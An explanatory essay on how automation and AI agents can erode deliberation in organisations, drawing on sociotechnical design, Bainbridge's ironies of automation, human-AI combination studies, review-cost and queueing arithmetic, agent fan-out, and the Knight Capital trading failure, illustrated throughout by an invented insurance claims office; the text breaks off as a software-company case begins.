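# How automation can degrade deliberation and decision-making in organisations

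## What organisational deliberation is and where automation enters it

Organisational deliberation is how people in an organisation, alone or together, interpret a situation, weigh options and decide what to do. Much of it happens outside meetings, as when an adviser rings a colleague about an odd case or a manager rereads a file and changes her mind. In many organisations, automated systems now do part of this work. They collect facts, sort them, recommend a decision and sometimes carry it out. The newest of these systems, AI agents, can do all of this in one run. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out many steps, with little or no instruction between them.

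An automated system can do its own part well while the people around it get worse at theirs. Engineers and psychologists encountered this problem in process plants and aircraft decades before language models existed. Organisational researchers approached it differently, by asking what office work consists of when nobody can write out its steps beforehand.

### The deliberation as a unit of work

Calvin Pava of Harvard Business School took up that question in *Managing New Office Technology* (1983). He came from sociotechnical design, a school that grew out of studies of British coal mines after the Second World War and tries to fit machinery and social arrangements to each other. Its standard method suited factories. *Sociotechnical Systems as Applied to Knowledge Work* (Oswald, 1998) describes how the analyst divided production into unit operations, each with an input, a change of state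 and an output, then drew up a matrix of the deviations that spoil the product and gave control of each deviation to the people nearest its source. Pava thought this method failed in management, research and professional work, where the inputs are ambiguous, the steps have no fixed order and the people involved change with the problem.

He therefore made the deliberation the unit of design, instead of the single job or the fixed team. *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the “Digital Coal Mines”* (Austrom and Ordowich, 2018) quotes his definition of deliberations as "reflective and communicative behaviors concerning a particular topic", by which people reduce the equivocality of a problem. A problem is equivocal when the same facts support more than one reading, so more facts may not settle it.

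To map a deliberation, the designer writes down its topic, the forums where people discuss it (a weekly meeting, a message thread, a corridor), who takes part and who should. The participants form what Pava called a discretionary coalition, an alliance specific to the topic. Its members hold different values and need to understand one another, but they do not have to share a goal. The result can be a decision, a disagreement brought into the open, or a new view of the problem. Austrom and Ordowich, in *North American Design of Nonroutine Work Systems (1980s–1990s)*, add that anyone who takes a position must be able to explain why in terms the others can accept.

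The evidence that organisations decide better when they are designed this way comes mainly from individual cases. In one that Austrom and Ordowich retell, a fast-growing maker of microcomputer devices had decided to install a new computer system for customer support, but its managers doubted that the system as specified would deliver the support they wanted. A design team proposed six regional support teams, and after a year customer satisfaction had risen significantly. But the redesign also introduced cross-training and pay for added skills, and the account includes no comparison unit, so it is impossible to tell which change raised satisfaction. Ron Purser's 1990 study of a corporate research and development function, which they also report, is more useful for diagnosing problems. He used surveys and observation to trace project delays to knowledge that was missing when decisions were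 made, too little time for thought and poor records of earlier projects. He and his colleagues later sorted the obstacles into four groups: lack of a common frame of reference, lack of knowledge, failure to share knowledge and failure to use it.

Designers still use Pava's unit. Winby and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)*, apply it to collaboration between people and machines, but narrow it to structured group discussion. Pava's wider sense, which includes a person thinking alone, is better for studying automation because a system can change what one person thinks before any group meets.

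### A claims office

In an invented example, a customer reports a ruined kitchen floor to an insurer's household claims office. The policy covers a burst pipe but excludes a leak that the owner ignored for months. The facts are equivocal in Pava's sense, because the photographs show a dark stain with faint rings around it, the plumber's invoice mentions a failed joint, and the customer says it all happened overnight.

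At first, human assessors handle everything. An assessor reads the file, rings the plumber, takes awkward claims to a Thursday meeting and sends large payments to a senior colleague for approval. Then the insurer brings in an AI system that reads each file and proposes an amount with a short justification. A reviewer, the person who must approve a proposal before it takes effect, accepts or changes it. Some years later, AI agents run claims from first notice to payment, and people see the exceptions the agents pass to them, plus a sample of the rest.

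Under each arrangement somebody or something has to notice, interpret, propose, discuss, approve, act and learn.

| Step | Assessors | AI proposals, human approval | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An assessor spots the rings in the photograph | The system extracts its standard fields, and the reviewer sees those first | An agent reads the file and requests further documents |
| Interpret | She weighs a burst pipe against a slow leak | The system labels the claim | An agent classifies the claim and passes on a summary |
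| Propose | She drafts an offer | The system gives one amount | An agent sets the amount |
| Discuss | The Thursday meeting | Only if the reviewer raises the claim | Agents may exchange critiques; people seldom join in |
| Approve | A senior colleague, for large sums | The reviewer, for every claim | A rule, or a person for exceptions |
| Act | She writes to the customer and pays | The system pays after approval | An agent writes and pays |
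| Learn | The team hears how disputes ended | Corrections go into a log | Results go into a log or a memory store |

The list makes the process look more orderly than it is. People go back from discussing to noticing, and a dispute can reopen the interpretation after the money has been paid. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, suggested that an office's orderly work produces its procedural structure, and that no enduring structure lies behind that work. If she is right, a firm that automates the steps in its procedure manual may leave out the work that put those steps in order, such as the call to the plumber.

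Many claims need no deliberation. Pava devised his method for non-routine work, and most of what reaches such an office would be routine. For a cracked hob, for example, the office checks a price list and pays. But unclear claims aren't marked as unclear when they arrive. Someone has to notice them, and this is among the first tasks that the insurer automates.

### Noticing and making sense

The assessor's interpretation of the stain is an example of sense-making, which means forming and revising an account of what is going on from incomplete and ambiguous signs. The organisational theorist Karl Weick, who made the term standard, held that people settle for an account plausible enough to act on, and that their actions then reveal further signs. The assessor supposes that the leak was slow and rings the plumber to check. He tells her that he has replaced the same make of joint in four other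 houses on the estate, always behind the kitchen units where no owner would look. This information, which the claim form had no field for, leads her to a different account, in which the customer is blameless and the supplier of the joints may owe the insurer money.

Situation awareness is a related idea from the study of pilots and other operators. Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The assessor perceives the rings, understands that they suggest repeated wetting, and anticipates that a refusal will bring a complaint. A gap at the first level affects the other two, because a reviewer who receives only the words "water damage, kitchen" does not know about the rings and so cannot infer repeated wetting. Situation awareness is what someone knows about a situation at a given moment,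 and sense-making is the activity that produces that knowledge and occasionally overturns it. People who must act together also need their awareness to overlap, which researchers call shared situation awareness.

### Four functions that a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a way to specify which parts of a task they were automating, and how far. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The scale for choosing an action has ten levels and originated in earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option, or carries it out once the person approves. One level higher,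 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

The insurer's first AI system is near the middle of that scale for choosing, because a reviewer approves every payment, but close to the top for gathering and analysing information. An organisation chart would show only the approval. However, most of what the reviewer knows about a claim is information the system selected and labelled, so she may have much less freedom to choose than the scale suggests.

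Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They wanted designers to judge a design first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, skills and complacency (checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant). Critics within human-factors research, the field that studies how people work with machines, reply that a model built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex plants. The model is also limited for offices because it describes an operator and a machine, with no separate place for discussion or learning. Its four functions cover only noticing, interpreting, proposing and acting, though its level of automation does determine what a person's approval involves.

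An AI agent spans all four functions, and often several agents divide them up. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, describes collections of agents in which some plan and retrieve while others draft, criticise and combine, all before a person sees anything. The lawyer or analyst who receives the result may be unable to see how the agents passed work to one another. Context can be lost in these handovers, a compressed summary can be mistaken for the full record, and agents can repeat one another's errors until they agree without independent evidence. In the claims office, one agent might reduce the photographs to a phrase and three more might then agree on the amount, and the log would show the discussion step as complete. Liu supports the theory with a simulation of 8,000 synthetic tasks and recorded runs of real language-model agents, and offers both as evidence about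 mechanisms. They do not provide an estimate of how often agents fail in these ways in ordinary use.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what is left for people to do once a machine does most of the work. It focuses on process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, mainly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

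Taking over from a machine requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring a machine may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people use it less often. They gain a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom instruction does not replace that experience.

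It also requires context. Operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in quickly doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information. Since a takeover usually means that something is wrong, the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment, but automation has made operators less skilled and busier.

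Monitoring an automated system is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited evidence from vigilance research that attention to a source on which little happens fades within about half an hour, but she saw a worse problem. The firm installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check it. Nobody can follow its calculations in real time, so the operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If the firm automated because human judgement was inadequate to the task, it is hard to see what that judgement is worth. Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

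The paper is a few pages long and reports no experiment of Bainbridge's own. She cites studies to support some steps in her argument. She puts others more tentatively, including her suggestion that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Only part of this carries over to an office. Manual control hardly matters there, and a claim, unlike a reactor, can usually wait while someone reads the file. A reviewer can therefore rebuild the context of any one claim, but doing so takes up the time that the system should have saved. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

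The point about knowledge needs the least change to apply here. If the AI system settles simple claims, such as those for cracked hobs and obvious burst pipes, new staff never price the many ordinary floors that taught senior staff to recognise an unusual one. The office may not notice this for years, as long as former assessors do the reviewing.

### A good decision and a good deliberation

Even if the system's proposals are right more often than the assessors' were, judging whether the office has lost anything requires distinguishing a decision from the deliberation behind it. A decision is good if the answer was right, or was the best one available given what people could have known. Deliberation is good if people noticed what mattered, considered another reading, heard from those who knew something and gave reasons that somebody could test. The two don't always go together, because a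 careless assessor can pay the right amount by luck and a careful team can be wrong about a floor. When a reviewer approves a correct proposal without reading it, the decision is good but the reviewer has not deliberated.

When an insurer handles many similar claims and gets quick, reliable feedback, the answer on each claim may be all that matters, and discussing each one would waste money. The case for deliberating depends on what it produces besides the answer.

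Deliberation can also bring out knowledge that isn't recorded in any file. The plumber's remark about the joints reached the insurer because an assessor rang him, and it became useful when she repeated it on Thursday to colleagues with claims from the same estate. Purser similarly found that projects stalled when people failed to share or use what they knew, though this finding comes from one corporation's research and development function and is decades older than today's language-model systems.

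Discussion can also catch errors, provided that the participants hold different views. Pava wanted members deliberately chosen for their divergent points of view so that they would disagree. Austrom and Ordowich contrast this with participative management, which implicitly emphasises harmony. The claim that disagreement catches errors is plausible, but their cases do not measure how many mistakes it catches or introduces.

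Staff also learn from deliberation, because discussing one claim changes how they read later ones. If Bainbridge is right that working knowledge grows only through use and feedback, an office can keep issuing correct answers while its staff lose the ability to produce or judge them, and this loss will not show up in the payment figures.

Accountability is harder to hand over than any of this. Liu observes that lawyers remain answerable for their advice and engineers for deployment even when agents have done the work, and argues that a slightly worse answer with its evidence attached may be more useful than a better one that nobody can trace. When a customer asks why the insurer refused a claim, a reviewer who merely approved the refusal can do little more than repeat the system's justification.

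## Choosing which decisions need deliberation

The best argument for automating a decision is that people often decide worse than a simple rule does, even when they are experienced and have discussed the case. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts about patients with forecasts from a formula. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person considers the data informally and sometimes discusses them with others, for example at a case conference. In the mechanical method, an explicit procedure such as an equation gives the answer. The clinical method is thus a small-scale form of deliberation, and across 136 studies the mechanical method almost always did as well or better.

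*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction, which uses a formula, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgement. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Where the two are about equally accurate, the formula still has the advantage, because it takes almost no staff time to run, while a case conference takes up several people's morning.

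These comparisons test how well people and formulas combine a given set of data, but not how well people find the data in the first place. The assessor who rang the plumber collected information that would not have been available to any formula in the claims office.

### Overruling the rule

One compromise is to show people the rule's answer and let them overrule it when they know something it omits. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this approach in 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. The firms wanted recruits who would stay, since the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Locations adopted the test at different dates, so the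 researchers could compare recruits hired with and without it. Testing lengthened recruits' stay by about 25%.

The researchers then counted exceptions, cases where a manager hired someone with a worse colour while a better-rated applicant from the same pool went unhired. Across 445 managers, those who were one standard deviation above average in exceptions hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should have ended up with better recruits. Some of the applicants they passed over were hired there in a later month. Among these, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer than the reds whom managers had preferred to them. The researchers also had hourly output for about a quarter of recruits, and they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

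Hoffman and colleagues did not randomly assign discretion to these managers. Their data also don't record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when they kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such cases are less likely. It is less clear how far the finding applies elsewhere. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they chose, so they had few chances to discover their own mistakes, and the researchers accept that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in skilled work. The usefulness of automated assessments also varies with the job. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, suggests that AI interview reports may be most informative in early-career technical hiring, where résumés are weak evidence.

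### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Measured by Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

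Whether combining people with AI improved decisions depended largely on which was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the task was classifying bird photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than either alone where people were stronger (an effect size of 0.46), and worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (an effect size of −0.54).

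*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments behind this evidence predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect. It was reasonable to expect generative AI to end the pattern.

So far it has not. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments involving generative AI, yielding 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone. The second figure is the one that matters for automation, but the evidence for it is weaker. It rests on 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few studies had measured the AI alone,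 and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

The bird-photograph result also looks less secure now. In the newer experiments, people working with AI did much better than people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. AI advice may therefore add little when people are better at the task. Having people and AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results. However, the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that tried this, and the newer comparison is still exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

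A vendor can truthfully report that staff do better with its system than without it, even if those staff make the system's answers worse. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) likewise distinguishes between improving on unaided people and improving on the strongest available arrangement. If a system could run alone, the firm should compare its accuracy alone with its accuracy after staff review its answers.

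### What a review is worth

That comparison needs three quantities: the errors that reviewers correct, the right answers that they overturn, and the cost of their time. If F is the number of errors fixed, S the number of right answers spoiled, L the cost of one error, N the number of cases and c the cost of reviewing one, then

Worth of review = L × (F − S) − c × N

Suppose the claims office handles 1,000 cases and the AI system gets 900 of them right. An error costs $2,000 and a review costs $15, so reviewing every case costs $15,000. If reviewers fix 40 errors but make 30 right answers wrong, they prevent a net 10 errors, worth $20,000, and the office gains $5,000. If they fix 40 but make 50 right answers wrong, they add a net 10 errors and the office loses $35,000. To break even, reviewers must fix 7.5 more errors than they cause.

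In a formula from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the numbers of fixed and spoiled answers depend on how often the reviewer would be right alone and how often she keeps her own view when it differs from the system's. Suppose she would be right alone in 80% of cases, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. She would have had the right answer for 80 of the system's 100 errors, and if she keeps her own view in half of those, she fixes 40. She would have been wrong on about 180 of its 900 right answers, and if she keeps her own view in a sixth of those, she spoils 30. If she kept her own view half the time in both situations, she would spoil 90 and the review would lose $115,000. A reviewer who keeps her own view more often is therefore no improvement unless she can also tell good advice from bad. If misleading photographs cause her and the system to make the same mistakes, she fixes fewer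 than 40 errors.

A worthwhile review can become wasteful when the system improves. Suppose the next version gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and reviewers still catch 40% of its errors and spoil one right answer in 30. They now fix 20 errors and spoil about 32 right answers, so the review loses more than $38,000, where it used to gain $5,000. This assumes they check as carefully as before, though people tend to check less as a system improves.

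To use the calculation, an office needs someone independent to rework its overrides, the cases where a human decision replaced or blocked the system's proposal, and establish whether the human or the system was right. Counting the overrides doesn't show whether review is worthwhile, since the profitable review above has 70 and the costly one 90. Cases that the reviewers left unchanged don't affect F or S, so the office needn't reopen them for this purpose. But 1,000 cases are too few to show whether the review gains or loses money. With 40 fixes and 30 spoiled answers, chance could move the difference by about 16 either way, which puts the true value between a loss of about $28,000 and a gain of about $38,000. The office would need more than 40,000 cases to be confident that a net gain of 10 per thousand exceeds the break-even point.

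It should also count fixes and spoiled answers separately for each kind of case. The review that lost money had 40 fixes and 50 spoiled answers. Suppose that in 100 of the claims the photographs and the plumber's invoice suggest different causes, and that reviewers fix 30 errors there and spoil only 5 right answers. In the other 900 claims they fix 10 errors and spoil 45 right answers. Reviewing only the 100 conflicting claims would gain $48,500, while reviewing the rest would lose $83,500. An office that saw only the total would cancel the whole review and miss the gain from the conflicting claims.

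This works only if the office can identify the conflicting claims beforehand. A simple check, such as whether two documents give different causes, may be enough. Relying on the system's stated confidence is riskier. Margondai and colleagues cite tests published in 2024 in which language models' stated confidence was 80% to 100% regardless of their accuracy. Current models may do better, and the office can check this by comparing stated confidence with results on its closed claims.

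### What the calculation leaves out

All these figures come from past cases, so there are none for a new kind of case. If a manufacturer changes the glue in its floorboards, the system's accuracy and the reviewers' catch rate on old floors are poor guides to how they will do on the new ones. Margondai and colleagues list new problems among the areas where people still lead, but they add that the lead has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. A safer reason than this lead for keeping people involved is that someone has to notice that the cases have changed, and the past record cannot show who or what will notice first.

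The calculation also values every error at $2,000. Most mistakes about floors can be fixed cheaply with a second payment, but an assessor who notices that the leak has reached the wiring may prevent a fire. If just one of the 40 corrected errors would have cost $50,000, the review would gain $13,000 instead of losing $35,000. Rare, severe errors can therefore determine whether review saves money, and a sample of 1,000 cases may contain none of them. A firm should consider the worst plausible loss as well as the average one when it cannot undo an act. It should also consider whether a short delay would provide the facts it needs to decide.

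An organisation can't count errors without agreeing on the right answer. Hoffman and colleagues could call the managers' exceptions mistakes because the firms wanted recruits who stayed, and they checked productivity in case the managers had wanted something else. In the claims office, the finance director may see a generous payment on a doubtful floor claim as an error, while the head of customer service sees a refusal as one, and accuracy figures can't settle the disagreement. Hill argues for examining whose objectives define an AI-assisted evaluation and who can challenge its premises. Such disputes are usually about a policy rather than a single claim, so the office can debate the question once, write down its decision and let the system apply it to a thousand doubtful floor claims. The office has to reopen the debate when the results look wrong to somebody.

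A decision may need human involvement to be legitimate even where automation comes out ahead in the calculation. A customer whose claim an insurer refuses may be entitled, by law or ordinary decency, to put her case to someone who can change the outcome. Hill distinguishes authority, the permission to commit the organisation, from accountability, the obligation to explain oneself to people who can question and judge the decision. A reviewer who approves refusals without reading them has the authority but can't give that explanation. If the law requires human review, the insurer must pay for it whatever the result of the calculation, so it has good reason to ensure that reviewers properly consider each case.

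Deliberation on one case can also help with others, as the plumber's remark about the joints did. A tally of fixes and spoiled answers on individual claims would miss that benefit and anything staff learned from the discussion. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates from the experiments do not establish effects on learning, skill retention or organisational performance. A firm that wants these benefits could discuss selected claims for that purpose, which would cost far less than reviewing all of them.

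### Questions to ask before automating

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes five gates for banks deciding whether to automate a role. Automation must first bring a net benefit of at least 15%. The analyst then scores the role from 0 to 1 on four risks: losing unwritten knowledge, losing the ability to recover when the system fails, having to restore human oversight if regulators require it, and damaging trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of these rules out full automation. For instance, a British loan-approval role scores about 0.85 on regulatory risk, so AI does the work and a person supervises it.

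The procedure forces a firm to record considerations that a business case tends to omit, but it is less precise than it looks. The weights came from a consensus within the bank's AI laboratory, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied the gates to stylised roles, without following real ones to see how the decisions turned out. More seriously, none of the scores accounts for the errors that the supervising person would fix or cause, so the procedure could prescribe the kind of review that loses $35,000.

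The calculation and what it leaves out suggest some simpler questions, which a firm should ask about each kind of case separately rather than about a whole job or department.

| Question | Points towards automating | Points towards human deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Do people improve on the system's answers? | Audited overrides spoil about as many answers as they fix | Fixes exceed spoiled answers by more than the break-even number |
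| Can people find out something the system cannot? | Everything relevant is in the file | Someone has to ring the plumber |
| Does everyone agree what a right answer is? | Yes, and results arrive quickly | Colleagues want different outcomes |
| Can the firm undo a mistake? | A second payment puts it right | The act is final, or the damage spreads |
| Who may demand an explanation? | Nobody needs more than the price list | Someone is entitled to a hearing |
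| Does discussion help with later cases? | Staff already know all it would teach them | Staff learn from it, or see a pattern across claims |

For a cracked hob, all the answers are in the middle column, so the insurer should let the system pay the claim. Several answers are in the right-hand column when the claim is for a stained floor and the documents conflict. Many claims will be mixed, and for these the firm can often assign people only the part that requires a person, such as calling the plumber, and let the system set the price.

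The same questions apply to deliberation a firm has already lost. Losing it does harm only if it contributed to the decision at hand or to what the office could know, explain and do afterwards. If the Thursday meeting only ever confirmed the offers assessors had drafted, and nobody learned anything from it, the insurer did no harm by cancelling it.

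## Keeping pace with systems that act faster than people can interpret

An insurer that has worked out which claims need a person must still give that person time to look for signs, try out an explanation and check it with other people. The assessor who suspected a slow leak could have read the file faster, but she would still have had to wait for the plumber to answer his phone and for her colleagues with claims from the same estate, who met only on Thursdays.

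Automated systems keep acting while people work out what is happening. Suppose agents settle 30 floor claims an hour and the plumber takes two hours to ring back. By the time he mentions the joints, the agents have settled another 60 claims without that information. The number of actions based on a mistaken account is roughly the rate of action multiplied by the time people take to recognise the mistake and stop the system. A faster system therefore does more damage before anyone stops it, even if it makes no more mistakes per claim.

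Most rules for overseeing AI assume that people have time to trace, review and correct decisions. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that this assumption fails once systems make thousands of decisions faster than any committee could reconstruct them. The paper offers no data and treats the failure as all or nothing. In an office, oversight usually falls behind gradually, as cases wait longer, people spend less time on each one, or some go through without review.

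### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per case on average, so she can handle 12 an hour. If cases arrive at random and handling times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones, standard queueing theory gives the average time from a case's arrival to her decision:

Mean time in hours = 1 / (12 − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of her time in use | Mean time per case | Average number of cases in hand |
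|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 10.8 | 90% | 50 minutes | 9 |
| 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 19 |
| 12 or more | 100% | No limit | Keeps growing |

Between the second and third rows, arrivals rise by less than 6% but the time per case doubles, because she can't save up idle minutes. If nothing arrives between ten and a quarter past, she can't use that time on six claims that come in together at half past, and the busier she is, the fewer gaps she has to catch up in. A manager who sees her idle half the time at six cases an hour may conclude that she can take twice as many, but at 12 an hour the queue would never settle at a steady length.

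The formula overstates the delay in some offices and understates it in others. If every case took exactly five minutes, the mean time at 10.8 arrivals would be 27.5 minutes instead of 50. The mean would be longer than 50 minutes if cases arrived in bunches, as when a hard frost bursts pipes all over town on the same night. The averages also describe a queue that has run at the same pace for weeks, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty tray may never reach 100 minutes.

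Now suppose the AI system sends her 24 cases an hour, twice as many as she can handle. At five minutes each, the backlog grows by 12 cases an hour, and an eight-hour day leaves 96 unread, another full day's work. The queue is stable only if she spends less than 2.5 minutes on each case. To get the average turnaround back to ten minutes, she would have to spend two minutes on each, which is enough time to read the system's summary but not to phone anyone.

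The office could also send her fewer cases. If a tenth of the claims contain conflicting documents and she sees only those, 2.4 reach her each hour. She can then spend 15 minutes on each, and the average claim leaves her desk 37.5 minutes after it arrives. Sending a reviewer fewer cases can therefore give her more time for interpretation, but the office needs a reason for choosing which ones she sees. If it simply lets the claims at the back of the queue through unread, it saves the same time but no longer controls what gets reviewed.

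### Supervising several agents

A person who supervises agents has a similar limit, which robotics researchers worked out for people operating several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the time it can run unattended before its performance falls too far. While one robot runs, its operator can attend to others. The number that one person can handle, known as fan-out, is:

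Agents per person = (time an agent runs unattended / time each contact takes) + 1

If an agent runs for 20 minutes and each contact takes five minutes, the supervisor can deal with four other agents before she has to return to the first, so she can supervise at most five agents. If she also needs three minutes to remember what each agent was doing, a contact takes eight minutes and the limit falls to 3.5 agents.

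Even that is optimistic. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, note that the formula assumes an operator who switches between robots in sequence, and ignores false alarms. Five agents would take up all of the supervisor's time, and only if they needed her strictly in turn. If running times and contact times vary at random, as in the claims queue, each agent waits for her about six minutes per round on average. When contacts take eight minutes, the wait is about 15 minutes. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a different model and report that it is more accurate than those based on neglect time. In practice, the ratio has ranged from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

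The formula fits office agents less well than robots, because it requires someone to know how long an agent can safely run alone. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* instead uses activity time, which is how long a robot works before it needs another instruction. An AI agent's activity time can be much longer than the time it can safely run alone, because it may misread the claim in the first minute and then work for hours without asking for anything. A column in The Irish Times describes agents that go wrong without the crashes and error messages of other software.

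Longer runs may not raise the limit either. If an agent runs for 40 minutes instead of 20 and each contact still takes five minutes, one person can supervise nine agents. But an agent that has worked twice as long has usually done more that needs interpreting. If each contact then takes ten minutes, the limit is back to five.

Direct evidence on the strain of supervising agents is limited. The same Irish Times column mentions what researchers call "AI brain fry", the overload of keeping track of agents that work very fast and without pause. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who now advises on the future of work, told the columnist he had heard people say engineers should run ten agents at once, but he has learnt to run no more than two or three. That is one person's experience, and the right number presumably depends on how similar the agents' tasks are and how much checking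 each needs.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on them. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm.

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on the router that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. That server still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order reactivated that code. A change in 2005 had disabled the part that counted how many shares the router had already traded, so the server kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled.

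From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old code. It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to interpret the problem in the nearly 90 minutes before the costly trading began.

After the market opened, the router made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account, so they had perception, the first level of situation awareness, but lacked the second, understanding. The account mixed positions from several sources, and nobody could quickly tell where these were coming from. The firm's main risk monitor generated no alerts, didn't display the limits it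 was supposed to help people enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This would have been reasonable if the new code had caused the fault, but removing it made the old code on those servers start trading as well. Knight's staff were testing their idea on a system that was still buying and selling, whereas an assessor who suspects a slow leak can test hers with a phone call and loses little if she is wrong.

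The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that a second person's check of the installation or a procedure for dealing with the emails could have prevented the losses. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order is a regulator's case for penalising a firm, so it concentrates on missing controls and contains little about how staff reasoned during the 45 minutes. The software also did not use AI.

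The Knight case is evidence against the claim in *Delegation Without Living Governance* that rules written in advance cannot govern systems that move faster than their overseers. Knight had assigned the account a $2 million limit but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. A connected limit, set months earlier without time pressure, could have stopped orders as fast as the router sent them.

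In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as several firms' systems reacted to one another. According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, a fund's program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to recent trading volume and without regard to price. High-speed traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. Within the previous 12 months, the fund had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand. Prices in the futures market began to recover after trading halted automatically for five seconds. The futures exchange disputed the regulators' view that the fund's program had set off the fall.

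### A company that doubled its output

In most offices, work arrives a little faster each month than people can read it, though few lose money as quickly as Knight did. The best-documented example is a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed for 28 months in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to the code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the shared version.

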